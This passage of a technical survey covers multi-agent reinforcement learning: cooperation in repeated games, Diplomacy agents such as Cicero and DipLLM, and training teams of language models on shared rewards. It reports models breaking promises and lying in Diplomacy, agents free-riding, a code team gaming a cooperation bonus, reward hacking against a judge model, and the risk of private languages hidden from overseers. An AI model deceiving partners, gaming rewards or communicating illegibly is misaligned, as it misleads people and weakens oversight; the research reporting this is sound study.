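*Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* (Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to contradicting the claim that selfish learners need a special method. The researchers trained small sequence models to play 100-round prisoner's dilemmas, choosing each move based on the record of the game so far. Half the games were against another learner and half were against simple programs. Each program had five randomly chosen probabilities of cooperating, one for the first round and one for each of the four possible results of the previous round. The models weren't told which kind of opponent they had.

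With this mixture, a standard reinforcement-learning method led to cooperation, although each learner was trained to maximize only its own reward. Without the programs, the learners defected. They also defected when Weis and colleagues told them at the start which opponent they were facing.

Their explanation has three steps, and they tested each one separately. A model that plays many unknown opponents learns to work out how each one behaves during the game and adapt to it. This makes it open to extortion, because an opponent can exploit this adaptation to get the model to cooperate on unfair terms. When two models that had learned to extort trained against each other, each pushed the other towards cooperation, and both ended up cooperating.

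Language models also adapt to what they read in a conversation, so Weis and colleagues expect the approach to work for them too. But it could fail if the opponents are too similar. Piche and colleagues also varied the opponents, using a buffer of earlier versions of the models, yet without Advantage Alignment the models still became greedy, perhaps because the earlier versions were too much alike and soon included many greedy ones. Random programs behave in far more varied ways, and some reciprocate. Five numbers can define such an opponent in the prisoner's dilemma, but creating equally varied partners would take much more in a game like Trust-and-Split, where players also talk.

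## What has Diplomacy shown about cooperation and betrayal?

In the board game Diplomacy, seven players repeatedly choose whether to cooperate or defect over many turns. Players need allies to make progress, but only one can win, so everyone in an alliance may eventually have a reason to break it.

### How the game works

In Diplomacy, seven European powers (Austria, England, France, Germany, Italy, Russia and Turkey) compete for 34 supply centers on a map of 75 provinces. Each starts with three or four centers and the same number of units, and a player who controls 18 centers wins. On every turn, the players negotiate privately in pairs, but their promises aren't binding. Then they all write secret orders and reveal them at the same time.

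A unit can hold its position, move to a neighboring province, carry an army across water, or support another unit. An attack on a defended province needs support to succeed, and the supporting unit may belong to another player. The support order must match the move exactly. If Italy supports an Austrian army's move to Bohemia and Austria sends that army elsewhere, Italy has wasted its order.

Experienced players often stop anyone from reaching 18 centers and agree to a draw. A common scoring rule then gives player $i$, who holds $C_i$ centers, a score of

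$$\frac{C_i^2}{\sum_j C_j^2}.$$

If three players survive with 17, 10 and 7 centers, they score 66%, 23% and 11%. Seven equally good players average 14.3% each. The scores always add up to 100%, but the guarantees for two-player zero-sum games don't apply with seven players.

Most of the research uses a version without messages, called no-press or gunboat Diplomacy. Players can still signal their intentions through their orders, for example by supporting a neighbor's unit. The version with messages is called full-press.

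### Learning from scratch

In *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch*, Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2021) trained an agent called DORA entirely by self-play, with no human game data and no messages between players. A player often has more than $10^{20}$ possible combinations of orders on a turn, too many to compare. DORA therefore uses one neural network to propose promising combinations for each player and another to estimate how good the resulting positions are. It looks one turn ahead, finds an approximate equilibrium among the proposals, and trains both networks on the result.

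The algorithm randomly changes the orders of a few neighboring units to find good orders that the first network did not propose. If a variant does better against the current equilibrium, the algorithm adds it to the list of proposals. PSRO grows a population of policies in much the same way, but DORA adds orders within a single turn.

This worked very well in a two-player version, France against Austria. In 26 games against top human players, who could practise against it first, DORA scored 78% after an adjustment for luck. But it was still far from equilibrium, since an exploiter trained against the frozen agent won 90.5% of its games, or 85.8% when DORA also searched for overlooked orders during play.

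The seven-player game produced a different problem. In the games below, one agent plays against six copies of another. SearchBot is an earlier agent that learned from human games and looks one turn ahead. The "human-started" agent began with networks trained on human games and kept the human-trained proposals fixed during its training games.

| Single agent | Six opponents | Single agent's score |
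|---|---|---|
| SearchBot | DORA | 1.1% |
| DORA | SearchBot | 11.0% |
| DORA | DORA from a second run | 7.5% |
| DORA from a second run | DORA | 3.2% |
| Human-started agent | SearchBot | 36.3% |
| Human-started agent | DORA | 3.2% |

Both agents in the two middle rows came from the same training method, so a difference in strength can't easily explain those results. Bakhtin and colleagues conclude that separate runs settled on different equilibria. When two allies attack together, for example, it may not matter which one moves and which one supports, as long as they agree. Copies of one agent follow the same convention, but an agent from another run may support a move that its ally doesn't make.

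### A penalty for departing from human play

An agent that has to work with people can use human games to settle such choices. *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search*, a paper from 2021, introduced a planning method called piKL that does this. It first trains a policy $\tau_i$ to imitate people, then subtracts a penalty for departing from it:

$$u_i(\pi_i,\pi_{-i})-\lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_i,\tau_i)$$

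Here $u_i$ is player $i$'s expected score and $\pi_{-i}$ stands for the other players' policies. This is the magnet term from magnetic mirror descent, with imitation of people as the magnet. If $Q_i(a)$ is the expected score from action $a$, the best policy against fixed opponents is

$$\pi_i(a)\;\propto\;\tau_i(a)\,e^{Q_i(a)/\lambda}.$$

Suppose people choose action A 90% of the time and action B 10% of the time, but B is worth 0.1 more. With $\lambda=0.1$, the planner chooses B about 23% of the time. With $\lambda=0.01$, it chooses B more than 99.9% of the time. If A and B are worth the same, the planner copies the human frequencies whatever the value of $\lambda$, so it follows human habits where the choice is otherwise arbitrary.

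*Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search* reports that, in no-press Diplomacy, adding a small penalty to planning improved the score by about 5% and the prediction of human moves by about 6%.

*Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Bakhtin, Wu et al., 2022) used the same penalty throughout self-play training. Its agent, Diplodocus, models players with a range of $\lambda$ values to allow for some following human habits more closely than others. It chooses its own orders with a low value, so it can play good moves that people rarely make.

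Two versions of the agent and two other agents played in a tournament with 62 people. Each of the 200 games had one agent and six people, who knew that an agent was present but not which player it was.

| Agent | Training | Average score | Rank among 43 regular players |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diplodocus-High | Self-play, stronger penalty | 27% | 1 |
| Diplodocus-Low | Self-play, weaker penalty | 26% | 3 |
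| BRBot | Best response to imitated human play | 23% | 6 |
| DORA | Self-play from scratch | 13% | 32 |

Each agent played 50 games, so the standard error is 3 or 4 points, which is too large to show that Diplodocus is better than BRBot or the best people. The gap between Diplodocus and DORA is much clearer. Three expert players who reviewed the games without knowing which agent was which all picked a version of Diplodocus as the strongest agent and as the one they would most like to cooperate with.

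When Bakhtin and colleagues trained a DORA-like agent without a penalty, it became worse at predicting human moves over time, even though it started from networks trained on human games. Diplodocus-High became stronger while still predicting human moves well. In *No Press Diplomacy* (2019), Paquette, Lu and colleagues trained a network called DipNet on more than 150,000 human games and then continued with self-play. According to Bakhtin and colleagues, the self-play made DipNet perform better among other self-play agents but worse among agents that imitated people.

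This gives less reason to expect that language models will keep human conventions just because they were first trained on human writing. Self-play can train those conventions away unless something in the training preserves them, and some training loops for language models, including SPIRAL's, set the penalty for drifting from the starting model to zero.

The penalty still allows surprising play. In *AI Finds A Way* (2026), a player recalls a game in which Diplodocus moved into an Austrian home center early, which people would often take as an act of war. Diplodocus finished the game in a very strong position.

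### Cicero: planning first, then writing

Cicero, which Meta released in 2022, also had to negotiate. It combined a planner like the one in Diplodocus with a language model of 2.7 billion parameters, which is small by current standards (Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues, *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy*).

On each turn, Cicero first predicts every player's orders from the board and the conversation so far, using a model trained on human games. The planner weighs how good each action is against how likely people are to play it, and chooses Cicero's orders. It also picks orders for Cicero to seek from its negotiating partner, considering only those the partner is reasonably likely to choose. Both sets of orders form an "intent", which the language model turns into a message. If Cicero plans to move into Bulgaria and needs Austria's support, it might ask Austria to help with that move.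 Finally, filters remove messages that are nonsensical, contradict the intent or would be strategically harmful.

The language model learned to write by imitating almost 13 million messages from 40,408 human games. Each training message had to be labeled with an intent, meaning the orders it implied, but a player's final orders were a poor guide because players lie and change their plans. The team therefore trained another model on games in which players seemed truthful and used it to infer the intents. In a small test, the inferred orders matched the message 97% of the time, compared with 77% for a simpler method.

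Self-play trained the functions that the planner uses to propose actions and evaluate positions, with a penalty for departing from human play. The language model received no reward for winning, so self-play couldn't teach it that lying helps win games. Nor could self-play teach it a private code, which was the danger when Lewis and colleagues trained both of their negotiators in 2017.

Cicero played 40 games in an anonymous online league and sent 5,277 messages. Its average score was more than double that of the human players, and it ranked in the top 10% of participants who played more than one game.

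### Honest when written

Cicero bases its messages on the orders it intends to play that turn. Bakhtin and colleagues write that this choice "maximizes Cicero's honesty", although it may reveal plans that an opponent can exploit.

But Cicero makes a new plan every time it sends or receives a message, and at the end of the turn it plays the latest one. It could offer England support in Belgium, then receive a message from Germany that makes attacking England look better. The offer matched Cicero's plan when it was sent, but England would still experience a betrayal. Experts also judged that about 7% of the language model's messages in 126 test situations were inconsistent with its plan, before the filters removed any.

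In *More Victories, Less Cooperation*, Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues (2024) measured what Cicero did after making promises. They ran 24 games, each with two to four people and copies of Cicero in the remaining seats. People entered their planned orders before each round of negotiation and marked their own lies. A program extracted proposed moves from the messages and compared them with the planned and final orders. It counted a persuasion attempt as successful if the recipient adopted a suggested move that was not in the original plan.

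| Sender and recipient | Successful persuasion attempts | Messages flagged as broken commitments |
|---|---|---|
| Cicero to a person | 10.9% | 0.8% |
| Person to a person | 21.1% | 1.5% |
| Person to Cicero | 8.6% | 1.2% |
| Cicero to Cicero | 7.0% | 0.6% |

By this measure, Cicero broke commitments about half as often as people did. However, it wrote about twice as many messages per seat, so the number of flagged broken commitments per player per game was nearly the same, at about 1.3 for Cicero and 1.4 for people.

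The program was also unreliable. In a check against human judgment, only 51% of the messages it flagged were really broken commitments, and it missed 29% of the real ones. It looked for specific moves, so it couldn't detect a player who agreed to an alliance and then abandoned it. It also counted honest changes of plan as broken commitments if the player didn't announce them.

People trusted Cicero less than they trusted each other. They thought 14.4% of its messages were lies, compared with 7.1% of messages from other people. They also lied to it more often, in about 5% of their messages to Cicero and 2% of those to each other.

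### Winning through strategy

Cicero won 20 of the 24 games. But it filled 99 of the 168 seats, so it would have won about 14 games if every seat had an equal chance. A fairer comparison is the average number of supply centers for each power. Cicero averaged more than people did with every power, from 0.2 more as Italy to 6.9 more as Austria.

Cicero's messages seem to have contributed little to this. Wongkamjan and colleagues also ran 180 games between copies of Cicero in which only three of the seven could send messages. In some games, the researchers replaced those messages with random ones from old games. Real messages helped most when they were limited to moves, but even then they gained only 0.2 centers over random messages, which could be due to chance. By comparison, playing as France instead of Russia gained 2.8 centers. However, copies of Cicero may have less need to talk than people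 do, because they already predict one another with the same planner.

Cicero may have persuaded players so rarely because they distrusted programs, or because they expected its promises to change. Players knew that some opponents were programs, and they became good at identifying them during the game. In Meta's original league, by contrast, Cicero played anonymously.

In *Personalized Help for Optimizing Low-Skilled Users' Strategy*, Gu, Wongkamjan and colleagues (2024) tested Cicero's two skills separately by turning it into an adviser. In twelve games, 41 players received suggested moves, suggested messages, both or neither, and the setting changed randomly from turn to turn. Players gained slightly more centers with suggested moves, and the most with both kinds of advice. They did slightly worse with suggested messages alone. Beginners accepted 32.6% of the suggested moves but only 6.3%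 of the suggested messages.

### DipLLM: one unit at a time

Xu, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *DipLLM*, returned to Diplomacy without messages and trained a general language model, Llama 3 8B, to choose the orders. A player with ten units and 26 options for each has about $1.4\times10^{14}$ possible combinations. DipLLM chooses an order for one unit, adds it to the prompt, then chooses an order for the next:

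$$\pi(a^1,\dots,a^D\mid s)=\prod_{d=1}^{D}\pi(a^d\mid s,a^1,\dots,a^{d-1})$$

Here $s$ describes the board and $a^d$ is the order for unit $d$. The model makes ten choices from about 26 options each, but it can still coordinate the units because each choice depends on the orders already chosen.

The learning target is a policy from piKL, so it also stays close to human play:

$$\pi^*(a^1,\dots,a^D\mid s)\;\propto\;\tau(a^1,\dots,a^D\mid s)^{\beta}\,e^{Q(s,a^1,\dots,a^D)}$$

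To split this target between units, the method gives an early order credit for every good combination it leaves open. Suppose there are two units, and the right-hand side gives these weights:

| | Second unit supports | Second unit holds |
|---|---|---|
| First unit moves | 6 | 1 |
| First unit holds | 1 | 2 |

The first unit should move with probability 7/10, since the top row contains 7 of the total weight of 10. If it moves, the second unit should support it with probability 6/7. Multiplying the two gives 6/10, the probability of that combination in the original target. Xu and colleagues prove that this works for any number of units.

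Adding up all the later combinations would take too long, so the training method uses the value of the whole set of orders as an approximation for each unit. A useful order and a pointless one in the same set get equal credit, as in basic GRPO.

DipLLM learned from games played by DipNet rather than from its own play. piKL evaluated possible orders in those games, and the language model learned to imitate the orders, with more weight on those that had higher values. The paper estimates, based on the processors used to train Cicero, that DipLLM used 1.5% as much data as Cicero. The estimate doesn't seem to include the human games used to train DipNet.

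In games among several agents, DipLLM averaged 23.0%, Cicero 20.8%, DORA 5.7% and DipNet 1.8%. None of the agents searched ahead during these games, and Cicero couldn't send messages. DipLLM also won more than a seventh of its games against six copies of Cicero that did search ahead.

Having the model choose one order at a time mattered most to the success of training. Against six copies of DipNet, the untrained model scored 0.2% when it chose all its orders at once and 9.9% when it chose them one at a time. Training raised these scores to 0.8% and 29.4%. Training with PPO instead gave 23.4%, and DPO gave only 1.2%. The team attributes DPO's low score to how hard it is to tell which of two sets of orders is better in a seven-player game.

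All of DipLLM's opponents were programs, so its results don't show how well it would cooperate with people. The proof that its learning target leads to an approximate equilibrium covers only two-player zero-sum games.

### General models with messages

Some recent agents play Diplomacy without any change to their weights. One of them, Richelieu (2024), uses self-play. Xu and colleagues describe it as a prompted agent that reasons about other players, sets itself smaller goals and reflects on its play, so anything it learns from self-play has to reach the language model through the prompt. In their tests of no-press Diplomacy, an agent built with these techniques played too poorly to include in the main comparison.

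*Democratizing Diplomacy* (Duffy, Paech and colleagues, 2025) presents an open test system in which general-purpose models can play the full game, including messages, with prompting alone. Each model played France in 20 games against six copies of Devstral-Small, a 24-billion-parameter model. OpenAI's o3 scored highest, and larger models generally did better than smaller ones.

In a separate analysis of eight games per model, GPT-4o identified France's promises and checked them against its next orders. These are the shares of promises that each model broke, in percent:

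| Type of promise | Qwen3 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Kimi-K2 | Mistral-Small |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense | 34.1 | 18.9 | 49.3 | 28.7 |
| Neutrality | 25.3 | 10.4 | 29.9 | 23.2 |
| Joint attack | 62.3 | 59.8 | 61.6 | 78.1 |
| Support | 74.4 | 65.8 | 71.8 | 76.0 |

These rates are much higher than Cicero's, but they are shares of promises, while Cicero's are shares of all messages. Duffy and colleagues suggest that the models break the promises that would restrict them most, but incompetence could also explain much of this pattern. A model can often keep a promise of neutrality by doing nothing, whereas keeping a promise of support requires writing a correct order. The models often got support orders wrong, and the analysis counts a failure to act as a broken promise.

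The team also told models playing Turkey to win the goodwill of six hostile powers, all played by Mistral-Small. Lies and sincere apologies worked better than appeals to reason, empathy or fairness. The models lied in that test because the prompt told them to.

Prompts also strongly affected how aggressively the models played. When instructed to attack constantly, Devstral-Small won nine of ten games as France, up from three of ten with the original prompt.

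## How are teams of cooperating models trained together?

A trainer can give several models a single score for their joint work, which removes the incentive to betray one another that players have in Diplomacy. The models in such a shared-reward team have different roles or see different information. For example, one might plan the solution to a mathematics problem while another carries it out.

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Collaboration with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, describe this as a fully cooperative game in which each model sees only its own conversation. Training looks for the set of policies with the highest expected total reward:

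$$\max_{\pi_1,\dots,\pi_n}\;\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t R(s_t,a_{1,t},\dots,a_{n,t})\Big]$$

Here $s_t$ is the state at turn $t$ and $a_{i,t}$ is model $i$'s response. The reward $R$ depends on all the responses together.

In many teams of language models, a developer gives each model a role in its prompt and passes messages between the models without updating their weights. Joint training runs the same kind of conversation, then uses the conversation's score to update the weights, so each agent learns while its partners are also learning. *MAS-OPD* (2026) also tests an untrained team with the same workflow, to separate the benefit of training from the benefit of teamwork. The agents in a team may have separate weights or be one model with different prompts.

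### Who deserves the credit?

Suppose a thinker writes a plan, and a solver reads it and writes the answer. They make four attempts at the same problem, and GRPO calculates the advantages:

| Attempt | Thinker's plan | Solver's answer | Reward for each | Advantage for each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | "Be careful and check your work" | Right | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | Useful | Right | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | Useful | Wrong, through an arithmetic slip | 0 | −1 |
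| 4 | Misleading | Wrong | 0 | −1 |

The plan in the first attempt didn't really help the solver succeed, but training gives it the same advantage as the useful plan in the second attempt, which makes it more likely. Training also makes the useful plan in the third attempt less likely, because the solver made a mistake. Working out which agent's actions caused the result is the credit assignment problem.

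If useful plans raise the solver's chance of success, these mistakes average out over many attempts, though slowly, as with single sentences in Werewolf. But if the solver succeeds regardless of the plan, the reward doesn't train the thinker to improve, and the thinker can free-ride, receiving the team's reward without contributing.

### Training on the team's result

In *MAPoRL*, Park, Han and colleagues (2025) trained models to discuss a question. Each model first answers alone, then reads the others' answers and can revise its own. A verifier scores the answers, and each model's reward combines its own score with everyone's scores in later rounds. The models' rewards are therefore closely aligned but not identical, and a model benefits from correcting a partner's mistake. The experiments used Microsoft's Phi-3 models on school mathematics and on judging whether one statement follows from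 another.

In a simplified game, Park and colleagues found that training with a fixed partner discourages collaboration. This makes sense if collaboration is rewarded only when both models do it, because a fixed partner can't learn to collaborate.

MAGRPO, from Liu and colleagues, gives every agent the same reward. The team produces a group of joint responses to each task. At each turn, every agent's advantage is the team's total reward from that turn onwards minus the group's average, without dividing by the standard deviation, as in one variant of GRPO. Each agent uses this shared advantage to update its own weights. The method needs information about the whole team only during training, so afterwards each agent can act using only its own prompt.

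In the main experiment, two copies of Qwen2.5-Coder-3B wrote Python programs. One wrote a helper function and the other wrote the main function without seeing the helper. The team earned rewards for complete definitions, correct syntax and passing tests, and a bonus if the main function used the helper. These are the shares of tests passed, in percent:

| Team | HumanEval | CoopHumanEval |
|---|---|---|
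| Untrained, writing in parallel | 42.5 | 40.1 |
| Untrained, main function written second | 56.4 | 55.2 |
| MAGRPO, one turn | 61.6 | 71.2 |
| MAGRPO, with error reports and more turns | 68.4 | 75.0 |

HumanEval is a standard set of 164 problems. Some are too simple to divide, and on these the bonus encouraged fake cooperation, such as a main function that merely wraps the helper. Liu and colleagues therefore built CoopHumanEval from problems that divide more naturally.

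They also trained two copies of Qwen3-1.7B to summarise Reddit posts, one briefly and one in detail. The team's score rose to 94.5% of the maximum, compared with 23.2% for an untrained team working in parallel. But the score measured only the summaries' lengths, shared vocabulary and use of transition words, not their accuracy.

### When agents act at different times

GRPO's baseline can be a poor fit for an agent that acts in only some attempts. Suppose a team makes ten attempts and nine succeed, so the mean reward is 0.9 and the standard deviation is 0.3. If the team calls its fact-checker only in one successful attempt and the failed one, the fact-checker's advantages are $(1-0.9)/0.3=0.33$ and $(0-0.9)/0.3=-3$. The failure dominates the update, and such large values can make training unstable.

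Feng, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Dr. MAS*, instead normalise each agent's rewards using only the steps where that agent acted:

$$A^{i,k}=\frac{R^i-\mu_k}{\sigma_k}$$

Here $R^i$ is the team's reward in attempt $i$, and $\mu_k$ and $\sigma_k$ are the mean and standard deviation over agent $k$'s steps. The fact-checker's mean and standard deviation are both 0.5, so its advantages become 1 and −1. Feng and colleagues show that the shared baseline multiplies the main part of an agent's average squared gradient by

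$$\frac{\sigma_k^2+(\mu_k-\mu)^2}{\sigma^2},$$

where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the values for the whole group. For the fact-checker this is $(0.25+0.16)/0.09$, or about 4.6. With separate normalisation it is 1.

The experiments used Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 models in a two-agent team for mathematics and a three-agent team for search. Average accuracy over 16 attempts was 5.6 percentage points higher in mathematics and 15.2 points higher in search than for the same teams trained with ordinary GRPO. The share of questions with at least one right answer in 16 attempts was 4.6 points higher in mathematics and 13.1 points higher in search. The sudden jumps in gradient size also largely disappeared.

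This method controls the size of each agent's updates, but it doesn't identify which agent helped. The thinker and solver in the earlier example each act once per attempt, so their separate means and standard deviations equal the group's, and the useless plan still gets an advantage of 1.

GRPO also assumes that the outputs it compares answer the same prompt. *MAS-OPD* points out that in a team, the prompts diverge as soon as the agents write different messages. A solver that received a good plan is then compared with one that received a bad plan, and part of its advantage comes from the plan. *Stronger-MAS* (2025) groups samples by agent and turn to make the comparison fairer. It reports 96.0–99.5% accuracy on planning tasks, where single-agent reinforcement learning reached 14–47%. The average gains were 3.87–7.62% in coding and 9.0–17.93% in mathematics.

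### A main agent and its sub-agents

A main agent can also divide a task among sub-agents, for example by sending them to search for different facts. It may call one sub-agent five times and another not at all, so the amount of training data varies by agent and by attempt. *Multi-Agent Deep Research* (2025) introduced M-GRPO for such teams. The method assigns credit separately for the main agent and the sub-agents, and aligns their uneven training data so that they can train together, even on different servers.

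Training had two stages, first on simple tasks to learn the format and then on harder ones to learn to collaborate. In the second stage, training all the agents worked better than training only the main agent, which worked better than training a single agent. The trained system outperformed the alternatives on GAIA, XBench and WebWalkerQA, three benchmarks of research and web browsing.

Companies have reported much larger teams. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (Zhang, 2026) calls Kimi Agent Swarm, from the Chinese company Moonshot, the clearest public example of a trained main agent. Moonshot reported up to 100 sub-agents and 1,500 coordinated steps for version K2.5, and up to 300 sub-agents and 4,000 steps for K2.6. Among 84 papers and other sources up to May 2026, Zhang found no explicit method for training a team to decide when to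 stop.

### Removing one agent

A more direct way to assign credit is to ask what would have happened without one of the agents. Li, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-agent Collaboration*, do this with a method called CCPO. The credit for agent $i$ is

$$\Delta_i=R_{\text{joint}}-R_{\neg i},$$

where $R_{\text{joint}}$ is the team's score and $R_{\neg i}$ is the score without agent $i$. To remove the thinker, CCPO has the solver answer from the problem alone. If a right answer scores 1 and a wrong one 0, there are three possible credits for the thinker:

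- The solver gives the same result with and without the plan, so the credit is 0.
- The solver is right with the plan and wrong without it, so the credit is $1-0=1$.
- The solver is wrong with the plan and right without it, so the credit is $0-1=-1$.

Without the solver, there would be no answer to score, so the solver's reward mixes the team's score with the score the solver gets working alone. The team's score counts for more if the thinker has helped in the past.

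The formula gives the useless plan no credit. But CCPO then normalises the credits within each group of attempts at the same problem, which can undo the correction. Suppose the solver would have been right without the thinker in all four attempts in the earlier example. The thinker's credits are then 0, 0, −1 and −1. Their mean is −0.5 and their standard deviation is 0.5, so the advantages are 1, 1, −1 and −1, the same as before.

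The advantages can change if the solver's results when working alone vary, but then they depend partly on luck. CCPO samples these solo results independently and pairs each with one team attempt. If the solo results are 1, 0, 1 and 0, the useless plan in the first attempt gets a credit of 0 and the useful plan in the second gets 1. If they are 0, 1, 0 and 1, the two credits are reversed.

Li and colleagues prove that subtracting the score without the agent leaves the average update unchanged and can make it less noisy than it would be with no baseline. But GRPO already has a baseline, so this proof doesn't show that CCPO is less noisy than GRPO. Zhang (2026), in *From Reasoning to Agentic*, says a fair comparison requires restoring the same situation, continuing both with and without the action under the same rules, and averaging the difference. To judge one plan reliably, the solver would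 need several attempts with that plan and several without it, so training would take more computation.

The gains from CCPO were small. This table shows accuracy on MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, in percent. The last column shows the CCPO-trained solver without its thinker:

| Model for both agents | Untrained team | Shared reward | CCPO | CCPO, thinker removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
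| Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | 54.0 | 60.0 | 61.0 | 56.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 46.2 | 51.8 | 53.4 | 52.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 74.4 | 75.4 | 77.6 | 76.0 |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 46.4 | 78.0 | 79.4 | not tested |

CCPO and the shared reward differed by only 5 to 11 problems, in a single run of each. Results on other tests were mixed. For example, on AMC23, CCPO raised Llama's score from 25.0 to 35.0 but lowered Qwen2.5-7B's from 57.5 to 45.0. The solvers also did nearly as well without the thinker, so there was little credit to divide between them.

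### Lazy agents

In *Unlocking the Power of Multi-Agent LLM for Reasoning*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) found free-riding in ReMA, an earlier method for training two agents that take turns. A "meta-thinking" agent decides what to do next, and a reasoning agent does it. Both agents are the same model with different prompts.

In one example, two agents had to count the arrangements of the letters in ELLIPSE, which is $7!/(2!\,2!)=1{,}260$. The meta-thinking agent did the whole calculation itself but overlooked the second E, so it got $7!/2!=2{,}520$. The reasoning agent left its first reply blank and then repeated 2,520 as the final answer.

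To measure an agent's influence, Zhang and colleagues blocked the model's attention to one of the agent's messages and recorded how much the model's predictions for the next message changed. A small change means the message hardly mattered. Both agents influenced the conversation at first, but during ReMA training the reasoning agent's influence fell almost to zero while the meta-thinking agent's grew.

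They traced the problem to a term in ReMA's training objective that divides each conversation's update by its number of turns. If a two-turn conversation and a four-turn conversation both succeed with an advantage of 1, each turn gets a weight of $1/2$ in the first and $1/4$ in the second. Conversations with blank or copied replies had fewer turns in the first 20 training steps, so their turns were reinforced more strongly when the conversations succeeded.

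The paper argues that the division also favors short conversations when both attempts fail, but it should do the opposite. With an advantage of −1, each turn gets $-1/2$ in the short conversation and $-1/4$ in the long one, so training discourages the short one more. The division therefore favors laziness only if lazy attempts succeed often enough.

The remedy, Dr. MAMR, removes the division and makes two other changes. It adds a small bonus for influence, which it estimates by hiding a message and measuring how the probability of the next message changes. It averages this estimate over messages with similar meanings to reduce noise. The printed formula gives higher values to messages that make the next one less likely, which looks like a sign error. Dr. MAMR also lets the reasoning agent discard its earlier work and start again, and rewards it for doing so if hiding the old work makes a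 right final answer more likely or a wrong one less likely.

Putting the division back lowered scores on four benchmarks by 1.6 to 7.5 points, and removing the influence bonus lowered them by 1.8 to 10 points. Zhang and colleagues also tried scoring each turn with a separate judge model, but training collapsed after about 30 steps. They attribute the collapse to reward hacking.

These are the average scores on seven mathematics benchmarks, in percent:

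| Qwen2.5-Instruct model | One model, GRPO | Untrained team | ReMA | Dr. MAMR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3B | 45.7 | 30.6 | 42.6 | 48.1 |
| 7B | 55.1 | 50.2 | 52.0 | 58.4 |
| 14B | 58.1 | 55.4 | 57.2 | 62.5 |

ReMA teams did worse than a single trained model at every size, while Dr. MAMR teams did better. The average score gives small tests as much weight as large ones, so six more correct answers on AIME24 and AMC23 account for 2.5 points of the 14B Dr. MAMR team's 4.4-point lead over the single model.

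### Would one model do as well?

A team usually generates more text than a single model, and extra text can improve reasoning without any teamwork, so a fair comparison would give the single model the same compute in training and when answering.

Dr. MAMR's comparison doesn't do this. Before reinforcement learning, its model also trained on expert examples into which GPT-4o had inserted mistakes and restarts. Since both agents share weights, the team resembles one model reasoning over several turns. The extra turns and examples may account for part of the gain.

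Liu and colleagues compared their team of two 3-billion-parameter coders with one Qwen2.5-Coder-7B trained with GRPO, a comparison that matched size more closely than compute. The single model passed 65.6% of tests on HumanEval and 66.7% on CoopHumanEval. The one-turn team did worse on HumanEval (61.6%) but better on CoopHumanEval (71.2%). The team with error reports beat the single model on both, but the single model didn't get such reports. With ten tries per problem, the single model fully solved 84.6% of HumanEval problems at least once, compared with 71.0% for the one-turn team.

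The single model in the writing experiment, Qwen3-4B, was not trained for the task, so its much lower score is weak evidence that teamwork helps. The team was faster, though, finishing in 2.1 seconds instead of 6.6 because its agents wrote in parallel.

CCPO's experiments don't compare the team with a trained single model. Li and colleagues acknowledge that even their comparisons between teams don't use equal compute, because CCPO needs extra answers and checks. There is good evidence that training improves a team, but much weaker evidence that the trained team beats one model with the same resources.

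### What a shared reward leaves unsolved

With a fully shared reward, no agent can gain by defecting, because anything that lowers the team's score lowers its own reward too. Liu and colleagues show how splitting the reward can bring the conflict back. Two agents each choose A or B. The team earns 10 if both choose A, 7 if they choose differently, and 0 if both choose B. The trainer splits the reward as follows, with agent 1's share first:

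| | Agent 2 chooses A | Agent 2 chooses B |
|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 chooses A | 5, 5 | 1, 6 |
| Agent 1 chooses B | 6, 1 | 0, 0 |

If one agent chooses A, the other now gains by choosing B. The team therefore earns 7 instead of 10 in the equilibria where neither agent randomizes its choice. If both agents receive the full team reward, neither gains by switching away from the outcome worth 10.

Some remedies for free-riding also give agents different rewards. For example, Dr. MAMR's influence bonus gives an agent a reason to make its partner depend on it, even when the partner would do better alone. The bonus's weight of only 0.1 limits this risk but doesn't remove it.

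Agents trained on a shared reward also don't have to communicate in a way outsiders understand. MAGRPO has no penalty for drifting from the original model, so if a private language raises the score, training reinforces it. Even agents that don't exchange messages can develop conventions. In the coding experiment, the main agent had to guess what the helper function did without seeing it. In some trained teams, the helper handled the core of the problem and the main function added a backup.

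Such a division of work is useful only if both agents expect it, much like the crewmates' silence in Among Us. The agents in the MAGRPO, CCPO and Dr. MAMR teams were tested with the partners they had trained with, so their scores don't measure how well an agent would work with a partner from a separate training run.

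## Which equilibrium does training settle on, and does it work with strangers?

Agents that all get the same reward may still not find the best way to work together. Training improves each agent's response to the partners it currently meets, so it can stop at a poor equilibrium, or at a good one that agents from outside the team don't share.

### How the starting point decides a stag hunt

In the stag hunt, two hunters each choose between a stag, which takes both of them to catch, and a hare, which either can catch alone. Suppose these are the payoffs, with player 1's first:

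| | Player 2 hunts stag | Player 2 hunts hare |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1 hunts stag | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| Player 1 hunts hare | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

Joint stag is an equilibrium, because a player who switched to hare would get 3 instead of 4. Joint hare is one too, because a player who switched to stag would get 0 instead of 2. If the partner chooses stag with probability $p$, the average payoffs are

$$\text{stag: } 4p,\qquad \text{hare: } 3p+2(1-p)=2+p.$$

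Stag therefore pays more only if $p>2/3$.

Suppose two independent learners start by choosing stag half the time. Stag earns 2 on average and hare 2.5, so training makes both players choose hare more often, which makes stag an even worse choice. They end up both choosing hare and earning 2 each. With the same rewards and learning rule, if they start by choosing stag 80% of the time, stag earns 3.2 on average and hare 2.8, so they end up both choosing stag and earning 4 each.

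A shared reward helps, but players can still settle on hare. If each player receives the sum of the two payoffs, each gets 8 when both hunt stag, 4 when both hunt hare and 3 when they choose differently. Stag is then the better choice whenever the partner chooses it more than a sixth of the time. But if both always hunt hare, neither has a reason to switch alone, because that would lower the reward from 4 to 3.

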